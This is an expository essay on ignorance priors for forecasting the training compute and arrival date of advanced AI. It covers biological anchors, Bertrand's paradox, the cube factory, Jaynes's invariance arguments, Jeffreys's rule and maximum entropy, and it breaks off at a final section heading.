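# Ignorance priors over the compute and time needed for advanced AI

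## What it would mean to forecast AI from ignorance

An ignorance prior is a probability distribution for someone who has no relevant information about a quantity beyond, at most, its possible range. In forecasts of advanced AI, the quantity is usually either the computation needed to train such a system or the number of years until one exists. "Advanced AI" here covers both artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do, and transformative AI, which would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Many forecasts rely on comparisons with the human brain, evolution, or the time that earlier technologies took. Forecasters who distrust all such comparisons sometimes propose to start from an ignorance prior instead.

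### The basic terms

Suppose a traveller reaches a bus stop that has no timetable, and knows only that a bus will come within the next twenty minutes. The traveller's *prior* is their probability distribution over arrival times before they learn anything more. An obvious choice is to spread the probability evenly, with 5% on each minute. That 5% per minute is the *density*, which measures how concentrated the probability is around a given value. The *cumulative probability* is the total probability up to a given moment, which is 25% at five minutes and 75% at fifteen. The *median* is the point where the cumulative probability reaches 50%, here ten minutes. If five minutes pass without a bus, the first quarter of the distribution drops out, the remaining probabilities scale up to total 100%, and the median moves to twelve and a half minutes after the traveller arrived.

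Forecasters measure an AI training run, the process that fits a model to its data, by its total number of floating-point operations, or *FLOP*. Multiplying two decimal numbers is one such operation. A cluster running at 10^18 FLOP per second for a hundred days performs about 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took about 10^23, according to Scott Alexander in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), and the research group Epoch AI estimates that Google's later model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10^24. An *order of magnitude* is a factor of ten, so PaLM took about 1.4 orders of magnitude more FLOP than GPT-3.

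The *compute requirement* is the smallest amount of training compute that would suffice for advanced AI, given a stated level of algorithms. Suppose the requirement with 2020's algorithms is 10^30 FLOP. A project using those algorithms with 10^29 FLOP would fail, but 10^29 FLOP would be enough if researchers later found methods that do the same work with a tenth of the computation. *Effective compute* accounts for such improvements by multiplying physical training compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a stated base year. With 2020 as the base year, the later project's 10^29 physical FLOP count as 10^30 FLOP of effective compute, and the requirement stays at 10^30 FLOP in 2020 terms.

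### How a compute-based forecast fits together

This kind of forecast combines a probability distribution over the compute that advanced AI requires with a projection of the compute that developers will have. If F(c) is the probability that advanced AI requires c or less, and C(t) is the effective compute of the largest training run that anyone can afford in year t, then the probability that advanced AI is affordable by year t is F(C(t)).

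Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives 25% to a requirement of 10^27 FLOP or less, 50% to 10^30 or less and 75% to 10^33 or less. Suppose also that the largest affordable run is 10^25 today and grows tenfold every two years. It reaches 10^27 in four years, 10^30 in ten and 10^33 in sixteen, so the median date is ten years away, with a quarter of the probability falling before year four and another quarter after year sixteen. If growth is tenfold every year, all those waiting times halve, though the forecaster has not changed a single belief about what AI requires. (Strictly, these are dates at which compute suffices. A shortage of data, or regulation, could delay the system itself, and some cheaper route could bring it forward.)

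The best-known forecast built this way is a draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. She combined three trends, as summarised by Epoch AI: algorithms double in efficiency every two to three years, the price of computation halves about every two and a half years, and spending on the largest training runs doubles every two years after 2025 until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest country. She estimated the probability of transformative AI at about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Her median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

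The projection has not held up well against later data. Astral Codex Ten reports that effective compute has grown about 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra and Tom Davidson, in his 2023 successor model, had assumed 3.6-fold. The difference arose mainly because algorithms improved much faster than either expected. Growth of twelve orders of magnitude takes nearly twenty-two years at the slower rate and under twelve at the faster one. With the corrected growth figures, Davidson's model gives 2030 instead of 2043. Nobody can check the distribution over the requirement in the same way, because until someone builds the system, failed training runs can only rule out low values.

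Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, filled in that distribution by analogy with biology. The human brain shows that general intelligence is possible, so the computation that went into producing one might indicate, very roughly, what a machine will need. A *biological anchor* is an estimate of the compute requirement based on the computation done by a brain, a lifetime of learning, or evolution. There is no single right way to count this computation. One can add up the operations in one person's brain from birth to age 32, or in every nervous system since the first neurons, or one can estimate the compute needed to train an artificial network that runs at about the brain's speed. Cotra worked out six such hypotheses, with central values from about 10^28 to 10^41 FLOP, adjusted them in light of machine learning results so far, and took a weighted average. She reserved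 10% of the probability for the possibility that all six were much too low.

### The twenty-watt objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who had argued about such forecasts since the 1990s, thought the exercise worthless. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) is an imaginary dialogue with several generations of forecasters, and its central argument is about electricity.

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody infers that AGI will need 20 watts, or that it will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with that much power. Even a little knowledge of brains and computers is enough to see that the brain's power consumption is no guide to the machine's. A brain turns food into ATP, the molecule that cells use as fuel, and uses it to pump ions back out of its neurons, while a chip uses its current to switch transistors.

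Yudkowsky's next premise is that AI will use computation as differently from a brain as it uses energy. He admits that he has no details to support this, since nobody knows how the brain uses its computation or how the first AGI will use its own. He argues that comparing computation seems more respectable than comparing watts only because people know less about it. If they knew the mechanisms on both sides, whatever they turned out to be, the comparison would look just as futile. A person who is ignorant of both quantities should not treat one as a guide to the other. As he puts it, "An unknown key does not open an unknown lock." He concludes that forecasters should drop the comparison of computation for the same reason that they never took up the comparison of watts.

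Dropping the biological figure means no longer centring the forecast on it, however wide the error bars. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, a character called Humbali keeps urging him to be humble and centre a very broad distribution on that figure. Yudkowsky refuses because he considers the figure irrelevant, and so no better as the centre of a wide distribution than of a narrow one. He also points out that AGI requires less hardware as researchers learn more, and nobody knows how quickly that requirement will fall, so even a perfect measurement of the brain would not yield a date.

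The watt example refutes the general rule that similar feats take similar amounts of any given resource, because one counterexample is enough. But to argue that computation is like energy in this respect, Yudkowsky relies on a prediction about what people would think if they knew more, and the example does little to persuade a reader who doesn't share that prediction.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run Open Philanthropy, pushed back at roughly this point. His *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) describes a world in which he would take an interest in a forecast based on power consumption. In that world, there is a sensible measure of power that leaves out waste, and AI systems reliably improve as they use more of it. Machines matched insects when they used about as much power as an insect, and they are now coming within a few orders of magnitude of the human brain's power just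 as they begin to manage vision and speech. No one in that world has a better measure available. Karnofsky thinks computation has this sort of record and power does not. The main use of extra power, after all, is to do more computation. He also sees more reason to expect programmers to approach the brain's computational efficiency than to expect engineers to approach its energy efficiency.

Karnofsky's other reply is that the anchors are useful for setting rough limits on timelines, as he had already argued in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. If a brute-force method would work at some enormous cost, then by the time developers can afford it, someone will probably have succeeded by that method or a cheaper one. This holds even if the first AGI doesn't resemble a brain. Yudkowsky had anticipated this argument. Such an upper limit holds only if the brute-force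 method works at all, and he suspected that the GPT design, scaled up, would level off not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought that something close to that design probably would work.

On that point, events have so far favored Karnofsky. Astral Codex Ten finds that returns to scale have mostly held up, with no paradigm change of the kind Yudkowsky expected. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a 2026 rejoinder, argues that the recent practice of letting models compute for longer while they answer is exactly the sort of change in how AI uses computation that Yudkowsky had in mind. It also argues that, however the forecast turned out, averaging several guesses cancels their errors only if the process that generates them has some connection with the truth, so a forecaster who doubts that connection gains nothing from using six anchors instead of one.

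### From rejecting the analogy to an ignorance prior

Even if Yudkowsky is right and we discard the anchors, we still need F, a distribution over how much compute is enough, to use the formula F(C(t)). Trends in chips, spending and algorithms supply only C(t), so we can't forecast dates from them alone.

A Bayesian, someone who represents degrees of belief as probabilities and revises them on evidence, cannot simply decline to assign a probability. M-Phi's *The Principal Principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference* (2017) gives the standard position that a person's beliefs at any given time are captured by a single function, which assigns a precise number to every proposition on which the person has an opinion. Yudkowsky himself accepts the practical side of this. He advises someone who has looked for a sharper model and failed to put a numerical distribution on the uncertainty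 anyway, and to remember that it describes the forecaster's own ignorance, so better-informed people may justifiably hold a narrower one.

Defenders of the anchors also need a starting point. Karnofsky presents the anchors as a tool for moving one's timelines away from where they would otherwise be, which presupposes a prior view. A soft upper limit also leaves this open, since it shows roughly where most of the probability should end but not how it is distributed below that. The starting point was still missing four years later, in the comments on Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025). One commenter held that a person with an uninformed prior may rightly move a long way on a wild argument, so long as the argument has some connection to reality. Another answered that people will make bad arguments for any given year whatever the true year is, so hearing one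 should hardly move anybody. How far an argument moves a person depends on where they began, but neither commenter specifies the uninformed prior they both mention.

Ignorance seems a neutral way to fill the gap, because a forecaster who claims no knowledge of the requirement appears to favour neither early nor late dates and has no analogy to defend. The traditional rule for turning ignorance into probabilities is the *principle of indifference*, which gives equal probability to possibilities that one has no reason to tell apart. Someone who knows only that a die has six faces gives each face a probability of one sixth. The classical theory of probability rests on this principle, since it equates the probability of an outcome with the share of possible cases in which it occurs. Most philosophers have abandoned that theory. *On the Principle of Indifference* (2012), which defends it, attributes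 this mainly to objections to the principle, which critics call circular, narrow in application, dependent on unproved empirical assumptions, and inconsistent.

For AI forecasts, the charge of inconsistency matters most. Unlike a die, which has six obvious cases, a compute requirement that could lie anywhere between two distant limits has no given set of equal cases. Before dividing the probability equally, a forecaster has to choose whether the cases are equal amounts of FLOP, equal numbers of orders of magnitude, or perhaps equal stretches of calendar time. Skillful Reasoning's *The Problem of the Priors* says that the principle of indifference gives contradictory results depending on how one lists the hypotheses, and that philosophers do not agree on a remedy. If some rule picks out the right list, a person who knows nothing about the requirement still has a definite forecast to start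 from. Without such a rule, two equally ignorant people could apply the same principle to the same projection of compute and arrive at different dates.

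## Why "equally likely" depends on the variable

In 1888, the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand argued that telling someone to choose at random among infinitely many cases does not give them enough information to determine any probabilities. He supported this with a puzzle about a circle that philosophers still dispute.

### Three answers about a chord

An equilateral triangle is drawn inside a circle, with all three corners touching the circle. If someone picks a chord (a straight line joining two points on the circle) at random, how probable is it that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle? The principle of indifference applies because nobody has a reason to expect one chord rather than another, but it gives at least three answers, which Nicholas Shackel derives in *Brentano's Solution to Bertrand's Paradox* (2024).

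One can describe a chord by the angle it makes with the tangent, the line that just touches the circle at the chord's endpoint. This angle is between 0 and 90 degrees, and the chord is longer than the triangle's side when the angle exceeds 60 degrees. If equal ranges of angle are equally likely, the probability that the chord is longer than the side is 30/90, or 1/3.

Alternatively, take all the chords that run in one direction. They cross a single diameter at right angles, and the long ones cross its middle half. If equal lengths of the diameter get equal probability, the probability of a long chord is 1/2.

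We can also describe each chord by its midpoint. The midpoints of the long chords lie inside a circle with half the radius, and so a quarter of the area. If the midpoint is equally likely to fall in any two regions of equal area, the probability of a long chord is 1/4.

Bertrand concluded that "None of the three is wrong, none is correct", because the question was badly posed (the translation is by the philosopher of science John Norton, in *Problems for Probability*). Shackel thinks the midpoint method, which gives 1/4, is wrong. It assigns a probability of zero to the infinite family of diameters, because they all have their midpoint at the centre of the circle and a single point has no area. Even without that method, the other two still contradict each other, and Shackel holds that both can be made fully rigorous.

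### The cube factory

The conflict does not depend on the geometry. Bas van Fraassen, in the chapter "Indifference" of *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), gets the same conflict from a factory that makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 cm. Indifference over edge length gives a probability of 1/2 that a given cube has an edge of 1 cm or less. Indifference over the area of a face gives 1/4. Indifference over volume gives 1/8, because a cube with a 1 cm edge has a volume of 1 cubic centimetre and one with a 2 cm edge has a volume of 8. The event is the same each time, since the cubes with edges of up to 1 cm are exactly those with faces of up to 1 square centimetre and volumes of up to 1 cubic centimetre.

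The formula for changing variables shows where the conflict comes from. Let x be the edge length, with density p(x), and let y be the volume, with density q(y). The cubes whose edges fall in a narrow slice of width dx are the very cubes whose volumes fall in a corresponding slice of width dy, so the two slices must hold the same probability:

q(y) |dy| = p(x) |dx|, and therefore q(y) = p(x) |dx/dy|.

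The factor |dx/dy| measures how much the edge length changes for a small change in volume. If one variable is a linear function of the other, as inches are of centimetres, this factor is constant and a flat density stays flat. If the relation is nonlinear, the factor varies, so a density that is flat in x is not flat in y.

For the cubes, p(x) is 1/2 per centimetre and x is the cube root of y, so the density over volume is 1/(6y^(2/3)). This falls from 1/6 at a volume of 1 to 1/24 at a volume of 8. Volumes between 0 and 1 cubic centimetre get half of the probability, while volumes between 7 and 8 get about 4%. Someone who uses a flat density to express ignorance about edge lengths is therefore committed to a fairly strong opinion about volumes.

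Choosing the basic variable is harder for colour than for edge and volume, where one could argue that the volume merely follows from the edge. Neither wavelength nor frequency has a better claim to be the basic description of a colour. Norton imagines a book whose cover one has not seen, and asks about the wavelength of its colour. Visible light runs from roughly 400 to 700 nanometres, so indifference over wavelength makes the 400–500 band as probable as the 600–700 band. Frequency is inversely proportional to wavelength, so the first band runs from 600 to 750 terahertz and the second only from about 430 to 500. Indifference over frequency therefore makes the first band more than twice as probable as the second.

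### One range of compute, four probabilities

Suppose a forecaster thinks the compute requirement is between 10^26 and 10^41 FLOP, for a fixed level of algorithms, and claims to know nothing else about it. (The upper limit is the highest of Cotra's central values.) Whatever variable the forecaster picks, the probability that 10^30 FLOP would be enough is the length of the part of that variable's range that corresponds to requirements of 10^30 FLOP or less, divided by the length of the whole range.

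If every FLOP value between 10^26 and 10^41 is equally likely, the probability of falling in the favourable range, 10^26 to 10^30, is (10^30 − 10^26) / (10^41 − 10^26), or about one in a hundred billion. The median is the midpoint of the whole range, about 5 × 10^40 FLOP.

The *log-uniform prior* gives equal probability to each of the fifteen orders of magnitude between 10^26 and 10^41. Four of them lie below 10^30, so the probability that the requirement is below 10^30 is 4/15, or 27%. The median requirement is 10^33.5, because 33.5 is halfway between 26 and 41.

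The *log-log prior* is uniform in the logarithm of the exponent, so equal proportional increases in the exponent are equally likely. For example, the exponent is as likely to fall between 26 and 28.6 as between 30 and 33, since both ranges span a 10% increase. The probability that it falls between 26 and 30 is log(30/26) divided by log(41/26), which is 0.143/0.455 in natural logarithms, or 31%. The median exponent is the geometric mean of the limits, √(26 × 41), or about 32.6.

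Finally, the forecaster could put a uniform prior on efficiency, which is 1 divided by the FLOP requirement and ranges from 10^-41 to 10^-26. Requirements of 10^30 FLOP or less correspond to efficiencies of 10^-30 or more, which cover all but one ten-thousandth of the range, so their probability is 99.99%. The median efficiency is very close to half of 10^-26, which corresponds to a requirement of about 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

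| Variable with a flat density | Resulting density over the requirement C, up to a constant | Probability that 10^30 FLOP is enough | Median requirement (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP | constant | about 10^-11 | about 5 × 10^40 |
| Logarithm of FLOP | 1/C | 27% | 10^33.5 |
| Logarithm of the exponent | 1/(C log C) | 31% | 10^32.6 |
| 1/FLOP | 1/C² | 99.99% | 2 × 10^26 |

The second column comes from the change-of-variables formula, which also explains the extreme results. A density that is constant in FLOP puts 90% of the probability on requirements above 10^40, because 90% of the numbers up to 10^41 are in that range. A density inversely proportional to the square of C puts 90% on requirements below 10^27.

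Most forecasters would immediately dismiss both of these. One proposal for avoiding such paradoxes, which Norton discusses, is to divide the possibilities as finely as possible and apply indifference only to the smallest cases. With two coins, the cases would be the four combinations of heads and tails, rather than the three possible numbers of heads. Norton objects that colours have no smallest cases, because one can always split an interval of wavelengths again. But operations do have smallest cases. A computer can't perform half a multiplication, so the requirement is one of about 10^41 whole numbers. Giving each of them the same probability produces the first row of the table, with near-certainty that advanced AI needs more than 10^39 FLOP. A forecaster who finds this absurd is presumably not reasoning from ignorance alone, but also from some sense of how such quantities behave.

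The two middle rows nearly agree, at around 30%, but other natural descriptions of the requirement give quite different figures. Suppose that a model's error rate falls by about 11% with every tenfold increase in compute, and that the forecaster treats all values of the required error rate as equally likely. The probability that 10^30 FLOP is enough is then 45%. Or suppose that compute is proportional to the size of a model multiplied by the amount of data it trains on. A forecaster who treats the orders of magnitude of each factor as equally likely, with each factor ranging independently over half of the fifteen orders, gets 14%. The 31% in the third row also depends on the unit. If the forecaster counts in petaFLOP/s-days (10^15 operations a second for a day, or about 10^20 FLOP), the exponents run from about 6 to 21 instead of 26 to 41, and the answer rises to 41%. The other three rows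 don't change with the unit.

A forecaster can reach any answer between the first row and the last by choosing a suitable power of FLOP as the variable. The chord problem probably allows just as much freedom. In *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* (2007), Shackel points out that there are infinitely many ways to match chords with measurable quantities, and thinks it likely that choosing among them could give any answer from 0 to 1.

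### Several questions, or one with something missing

According to Shackel's article, a defender of the principle has two ways out, depending on what is wrong with Bertrand's question. "How much does Fred weigh?" has no answer until the speaker says which Fred, but that is not a flaw in the theory of weight. The equations x + y = 2 and 2x + 2y = 4 pose a clear problem that has no unique solution, and clarifying it further will not produce one. If Bertrand's question is like the pair of equations, the principle has failed at something it was supposed to do.

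Under what Shackel calls the *distinction strategy*, the question about chords is like the question about Fred. It describes several problems at once, and the principle can solve each of them. Under the *well-posing strategy*, there is only one problem, and a careful reading of it supplies the specification that seemed to be missing.

The philosopher Louis Marinoff took the first approach in 1994. As Shackel recounts, Marinoff objected that Bertrand never specified how to generate the chord. A procedure might start from points on the circle, a point outside it, or a point inside it, and each procedure gives a different question. Marinoff found consistent answers to seven such questions and allowed that there might be infinitely many. On this view there is no paradox, because different questions shouldn't be expected to have the same answer.

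This makes good sense for actual chords, because people can toss straws onto a circle, or spin a pointer at its edge, and count how often a long chord results. *Solving the Hard Problem of Bertrand's Paradox* (2014) likewise defends the principle, provided one applies it at the level where the randomization occurs.

Van Fraassen had already objected to this sort of reply. The principle was meant to turn an incompletely described situation into a definite problem, so it contributes nothing if the description must first state which variable has the flat distribution. Shackel adds that not knowing how someone drew the chord is just more ignorance, which the principle is supposed to handle. Someone who asks the way to the bank may mean the river or the place that keeps their money, and those are different questions. But once it is clear that they mean the river, they are asking one question,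 even if there are several routes. Shackel thinks Bertrand's question is also a single question, since everyone understands what it means for the chord to be longer.

Marinoff's side can still answer that there is no such thing as the probability of a long chord in general, and Shackel concedes that the matter is finely balanced at this point in the argument. The dispute continues in an anthology by Marinoff (2026), which reprints the 1994 solution with a response to Shackel's more recent criticism.

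The distinction strategy doesn't help the forecaster, whoever is right about chords. The compute requirement is a fixed but unknown fact about what a given level of algorithms can achieve. No random process produced it, and there is no series of similar cases in which to count frequencies, so there is no procedure to specify. The rows of the table also don't correspond to different questions. If each system takes the same compute to train, "Would 10^30 FLOP be enough to train one system?" and "Would 10^41 FLOP be enough to train a hundred billion of them, one after another?" must have the same answer. Yet the first wording suggests a flat density over FLOP and the second a flat density over 1/FLOP.

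The forecaster could make up for the missing factory with a model of how the requirement arises. Perhaps it is the product of many separate factors, or the result of a long series of improvements that each cut it by some percentage. Such a model may well be reasonable, and it would favour some rows of the table over others. But the forecaster would have to defend it with evidence about how algorithms have developed, so the probabilities would depend on that evidence rather than on ignorance.

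The forecaster could also treat the methods themselves as equally likely to be right and average their answers. The average of the four rows is about 40%. It drops to 19% if the forecaster leaves out 1/FLOP as too eccentric, and adding a row for the error rate or the size of the model would change it again. Shackel makes a more general form of this objection about chords. There are infinitely many ways of assigning probabilities to the chords, so averaging over them requires first deciding which sets of methods count as equally large. Bertrand's problem therefore arises again for the methods, and being indifferent among ways of making that decision would only raise it once more.

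The well-posing strategy needs something in the statement of the problem that singles out one variable. The physicist E. T. Jaynes thought the chord problem had such a feature, since the answer should not depend on the circle's size or position, and he obtained 1/2. Shackel objects that this solves only the special case of tossed straws. The forecaster has less to work with than Jaynes did, because the compute problem consists of two limits and a question, with no circle whose symmetries could be examined. On Shackel's account, indifference over a continuous range always presupposes a way of measuring which parts of the range are equal. Unlike chords, compute has a natural measure, the plain count of operations, but this is the measure that gives an answer of one in a hundred billion.

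In 2007 Shackel considered the distinction strategy refuted and saw no reason to expect the well-posing strategy to succeed, though he could not rule it out. His 2024 book, which shares the article's title, lists four kinds of solution. He now regards the principle as a necessary truth, because he thinks it makes no sense to give different probabilities to events that one has no reason to tell apart, so he can't simply discard it. He proposes in the book that a more general principle about belief limits the cases to which indifference applies. Such a limit would remove the contradiction, but if it excludes ranges like the one from 10^26 to 10^41 FLOP, the forecaster is left with the range and no probability for 10^30.

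## Rules proposed for choosing the variable

Several statisticians and physicists have looked for formal rules that produce a prior without anyone first choosing a variable. In *Prior Probabilities*, Jaynes (1968) based his on consistency, requiring that someone who knows exactly as much about one problem as about another start with the same probabilities in both. He derived consequences from this requirement, though he admitted that it sounds too trivial to have any.

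### Changing the unit

Suppose two forecasters know nothing about how much compute advanced AI requires, not even a range. Anna measures the requirement in FLOP, as C, and assigns it a probability density p(C). Ben measures it in petaFLOP/s-days, each of which is k FLOP, with k about 10^20. His number is therefore B = C/k, and his density is q(B).

A slice of width dB on Ben's scale has width k dB on Anna's, so the change-of-variables formula gives

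q(B) = k p(kB).

This holds whatever Anna and Ben believe. Jaynes's requirement adds the next step. Ben has no information that Anna lacks, and "some number of petaFLOP/s-days, I have no idea how many" describes the same state of mind as "some number of FLOP, I have no idea how many". So p and q must be the same function:

p(B) = k p(kB), for every B and every k.

Setting B = 1 gives p(k) = p(1)/k for any positive k, so p(C) = constant/C. The density over the natural logarithm of C is p(C) × C, which is constant. The range from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP gets the same weight as the range from 10^33 to 10^34, because switching to a unit ten million times smaller turns the numbers of the first range into those of the second.

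The log-uniform prior resolves the paradox of the cube factory, as van Fraassen shows in *Indifference*. If the edges are between 1 and 3 cm long, the probability of an edge of 2 cm or less is log 2/log 3, or 63%. The faces then have areas between 1 and 9 cm², and the probability of an area of 4 cm² or less is log 4/log 9, which is also 63%. Squaring a quantity doubles its logarithm, and the factor of two cancels. Similarly, if the compute requirement is between 10^26 and 10^41 FLOP, the probability that it is below 10^30 FLOP is 27% whether the prior is applied to FLOP, FLOP squared or 1/FLOP.

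Without those limits, 1/C is an improper prior. It gives the same weight to each of infinitely many orders of magnitude, so its total is infinite, and Anna can only use it to compare the probability of one range with that of another. She and Ben can agree on all such comparisons even if p and q are different functions. For example, if both use flat densities, Ben's is k times as high as Anna's, but k cancels when he compares two ranges. They also agree if both use 1/C² or any other power of C.

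Kass and Wasserman (1996), in *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules*, call this weaker condition relative invariance. It requires the two densities to be proportional instead of equal, so many more priors satisfy it. Of the four priors in the earlier table, it excludes only the log-log prior. So if we only want conclusions not to depend on the choice of unit, 1/C has no advantage over a flat density. To get 1/C, we must also assume that the forecaster's opinion would stay the same if the requirement itself, and not just the number describing it, were ten million times larger. That is a substantive assumption about AI, and it's very close to the conclusion the argument was supposed to reach.

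The argument does not apply once the forecasters know the limits. Anna's limits are 10^26 and 10^41, while Ben's are about 10^6 and 10^21. Because their problems no longer look alike, they don't have to use the same function under Jaynes's requirement.

### Choosing a different symmetry

A forecaster could also apply Jaynes's reasoning to powers of C. If developers increase a model's size and its training data in proportion, compute grows as the square of the size. Someone who has no idea how large a model advanced AI requires also has no idea how much compute it requires. They might conclude that the same density should describe a quantity and its square, or any other power of it.

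Raising C to the power m multiplies log C by m, just as changing the unit multiplies C by a constant, so the same derivation applies with log C in place of C. The density over log C is proportional to 1/log C, which makes the density over C proportional to 1/(C log C). This is the log-log prior, which gives 31% instead of 27%.

No density strictly satisfies both demands. If the density only has to stay proportional to the original when C is raised to a power, then 1/C satisfies both. According to Kass and Wasserman, this was the main reason the British geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys used a prior of this shape. It is probably the best formal argument for the log-uniform prior, but it holds changes of units to a stricter standard than powers, and ignorance gives no reason to treat them differently.

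The log-log prior also depends on the choice of units. Its density depends on log C, so the point where C equals one unit, and the logarithm is zero, has a special role. That is why its 31% rose to 41% in petaFLOP/s-days, and in units of 10^23 FLOP it would be 47%. One could reply that a single operation is the natural unit. Counting operations on individual bits instead, at perhaps a thousand per FLOP, changes the answer by less than half a percentage point. But a forecaster who gives this reply is using a fact about computers to choose the prior.

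Jaynes's best-known use of symmetry was his argument that the answer about Bertrand's chords cannot depend on the circle's size or position. In *The Well-Posed Problem*, Jaynes (1973) imagined someone tossing long straws at a circle on the floor. Independence of size ruled out the answer 1/3. For independence of position, he considered a straw lying across two overlapping circles. It makes a chord with a different midpoint in each, and he required both circles to have the same distribution of midpoints. This ruled out 1/4 and left 1/2. He and a colleague then tossed broom straws onto a five-inch circle, and the chord lengths from 128 successful tosses matched the predicted distribution.

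*Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* (Drory, 2015) derives all three of Bertrand's answers from the same symmetries. Drory imagines throwing a dart with a straw impaled on it, then turning the straw until the dart marks the midpoint of a chord. If the circle moves slightly, the dart stays where it is and becomes the midpoint of a different chord. Independence of position now means the dart is equally likely to hit any two equal areas, so the answer is 1/4. A spinner that selects a point on the circle's edge and then a direction gives 1/3.

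Drory also ran an experiment in which he stood a pointed stick on the edge of a circle and let it fall 700 times. It fell across the circle 363 times, and 123 of the resulting chords were longer than the triangle's side, a proportion of 0.339.

Drory argues that Jaynes thought his experiment confirmed an abstract argument, when the argument was a mathematical description of that experiment. Someone can use symmetry to work out the distribution once they know how the chord is selected, but not to decide how to select it. A compute requirement was never selected from anything, so a forecaster who adopts Drory's view has nothing to apply the symmetries to.

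### Jeffreys's rule

According to Kass and Wasserman, Jeffreys at first used a flat density for a quantity that lies between two limits, and a density of 1/σ for a quantity σ that can take any positive value. The compute requirement C fits both descriptions. Its density is 1/C if it is treated only as a positive number, and flat if it is treated as a number between 10^26 and 10^41 FLOP. The flat density implies a chance of one in a hundred billion that 10^30 FLOP is enough.

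In 1946 he proposed a general rule based on *Fisher information*, which measures how well an experiment can be expected to distinguish nearby values of an unknown quantity. A hundred tosses of a coin, for instance, distinguish a 1% chance of heads from a 2% chance much better than they distinguish 50% from 51%. If θ is the unknown quantity, its Fisher information is

I(θ) = the average of [d/dθ log P(data | θ)]²,

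where the average is over all the results that the experiment might produce. Jeffreys's prior is proportional to the square root of I(θ), so it puts more probability where the experiment can make finer distinctions.

The rule gives the same probabilities whichever variable a forecaster starts with. Replacing θ with another variable y multiplies the derivative in the formula by dθ/dy, and so multiplies the square root of the Fisher information by the absolute value of dθ/dy. The change-of-variables formula multiplies densities by the same factor, so the two priors agree. Under the principle of indifference, the probabilities can depend on the choice of variable.

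But forecasters must first agree on an experiment. Suppose that someone could measure the compute requirement with a typical error of 10%, whatever its size. The Fisher information would then be proportional to 1/C², and the prior to 1/C. If the typical error were instead a fixed number of FLOP, the Fisher information would be constant and the prior would be flat in FLOP. Forecasters therefore still have to make a choice, but of a hypothetical measuring instrument instead of a variable.

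The experiments that developers can perform are training runs. By definition, and assuming the developers use the compute well, a run fails if it is smaller than the requirement and succeeds otherwise. The probability of success is therefore always 0 or 1, and it drops from 1 to 0 when the requirement exceeds the size of the run. The Fisher information is zero on both sides of the jump and undefined at the jump itself, so Jeffreys's rule does not produce a prior.

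A forecaster could soften the threshold by assuming that the chance of success rises gradually as a run approaches and passes the requirement. The rule then produces a prior, but a strange one that depends on which runs are planned. A run is most informative about requirements close to its own size, so if a laboratory plans a single run of 10^30 FLOP, the prior peaks there, with about half the probability below 10^30. Changing the plan to 10^35 FLOP moves the median to 10^35. To get 1/C, the forecaster would have to assume a series of runs spread evenly over all orders of magnitude.

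Statisticians know this problem from simpler cases. In an example from Kass and Wasserman, the rule gives one prior if someone will toss a coin a fixed number of times, and another if they will toss it until it lands heads. Someone who does both experiments can reach different final probabilities depending on which came first, even though the results are the same. One defense is that the choice of experiment reflects something the experimenter already believes. For compute, that would mean treating laboratories' plans as evidence about what AI requires. The plans may be such evidence, but a forecaster who uses them is no longer starting from ignorance.

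### Maximum entropy

The *entropy* of a distribution measures how spread out it is. For a finite number of cases with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, it is the sum of −pᵢ log pᵢ. Jaynes developed the rule of *maximum entropy*, which is to choose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit what one knows. He described this choice as assuming the least. If one knows only the list of cases, the rule gives them equal probabilities.

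The result therefore depends on the list, as it does with the principle of indifference. Kass and Wasserman illustrate this with a die on a table, where an observer can see the top and one or two of the sides. Suppose the observer records the top number and whether the visible side spots add up to less than, the same as, or more than that number. Maximum entropy gives each of the fourteen possible records a probability of 1/14, so the six top numbers no longer have equal probabilities.

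A continuous quantity has no list of values to sum over, and replacing the sum with an integral doesn't work because the entropy then depends on the choice of variable. The entropy of a density over C equals the entropy of the same beliefs expressed over ln C, plus the average value of ln C. Compared with a forecaster who maximizes entropy over ln C, one who maximizes it over C, in FLOP, would therefore favor distributions that put the requirement higher.

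The usual remedy is to measure entropy relative to a reference density m(C), using the integral of −p log(p/m). This gives the same value in every variable if one converts m along with p. But if m is itself a probability distribution over the permitted range, the integral is at most zero, and equals zero only when p = m. With no further information, the maximum entropy distribution is therefore the reference density that the forecaster supplied. Kass and Wasserman call the procedure "rather circular", since choosing the reference is almost as hard as choosing a prior. Jaynes recognized the ambiguity in 1968 and introduced symmetry arguments to resolve it, so the rule has the same problems as those arguments.

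Maximum entropy is more useful when the forecaster does know something. Jaynes required the information to be *testable*, meaning that one can check whether any proposed distribution agrees with it. Suppose the forecaster knew that the exponent averaged 30 within the range from 26 to 41. The rule then gives about a 60% chance that the requirement, C, is below 10^30 FLOP, whether the reference is flat in FLOP, log FLOP or 1/FLOP. This is because the rule multiplies the reference density by whatever power of C gives the right average, and all three reference densities are themselves powers of C. Knowing this average would therefore settle most of the dispute about variables, but it is hard to see where the forecaster could get it except from a biological anchor or some other estimate they have already rejected.

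Maximum entropy also conflicts with Bayesian updating, the ordinary way of learning from evidence. If the average roll of a die is 3.5, maximum entropy gives each face a probability of 1/6. A Bayesian who learns that the roll was odd then gives 1, 3 and 5 a probability of 1/3 each. Someone who instead treats "odd" as another constraint and maximizes entropy again gets about 0.22, 0.32 and 0.47, because they still hold the average at 3.5. A forecaster with a constraint on the average exponent would face the same choice each time a training run failed.

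### Looking for the fundamental variable

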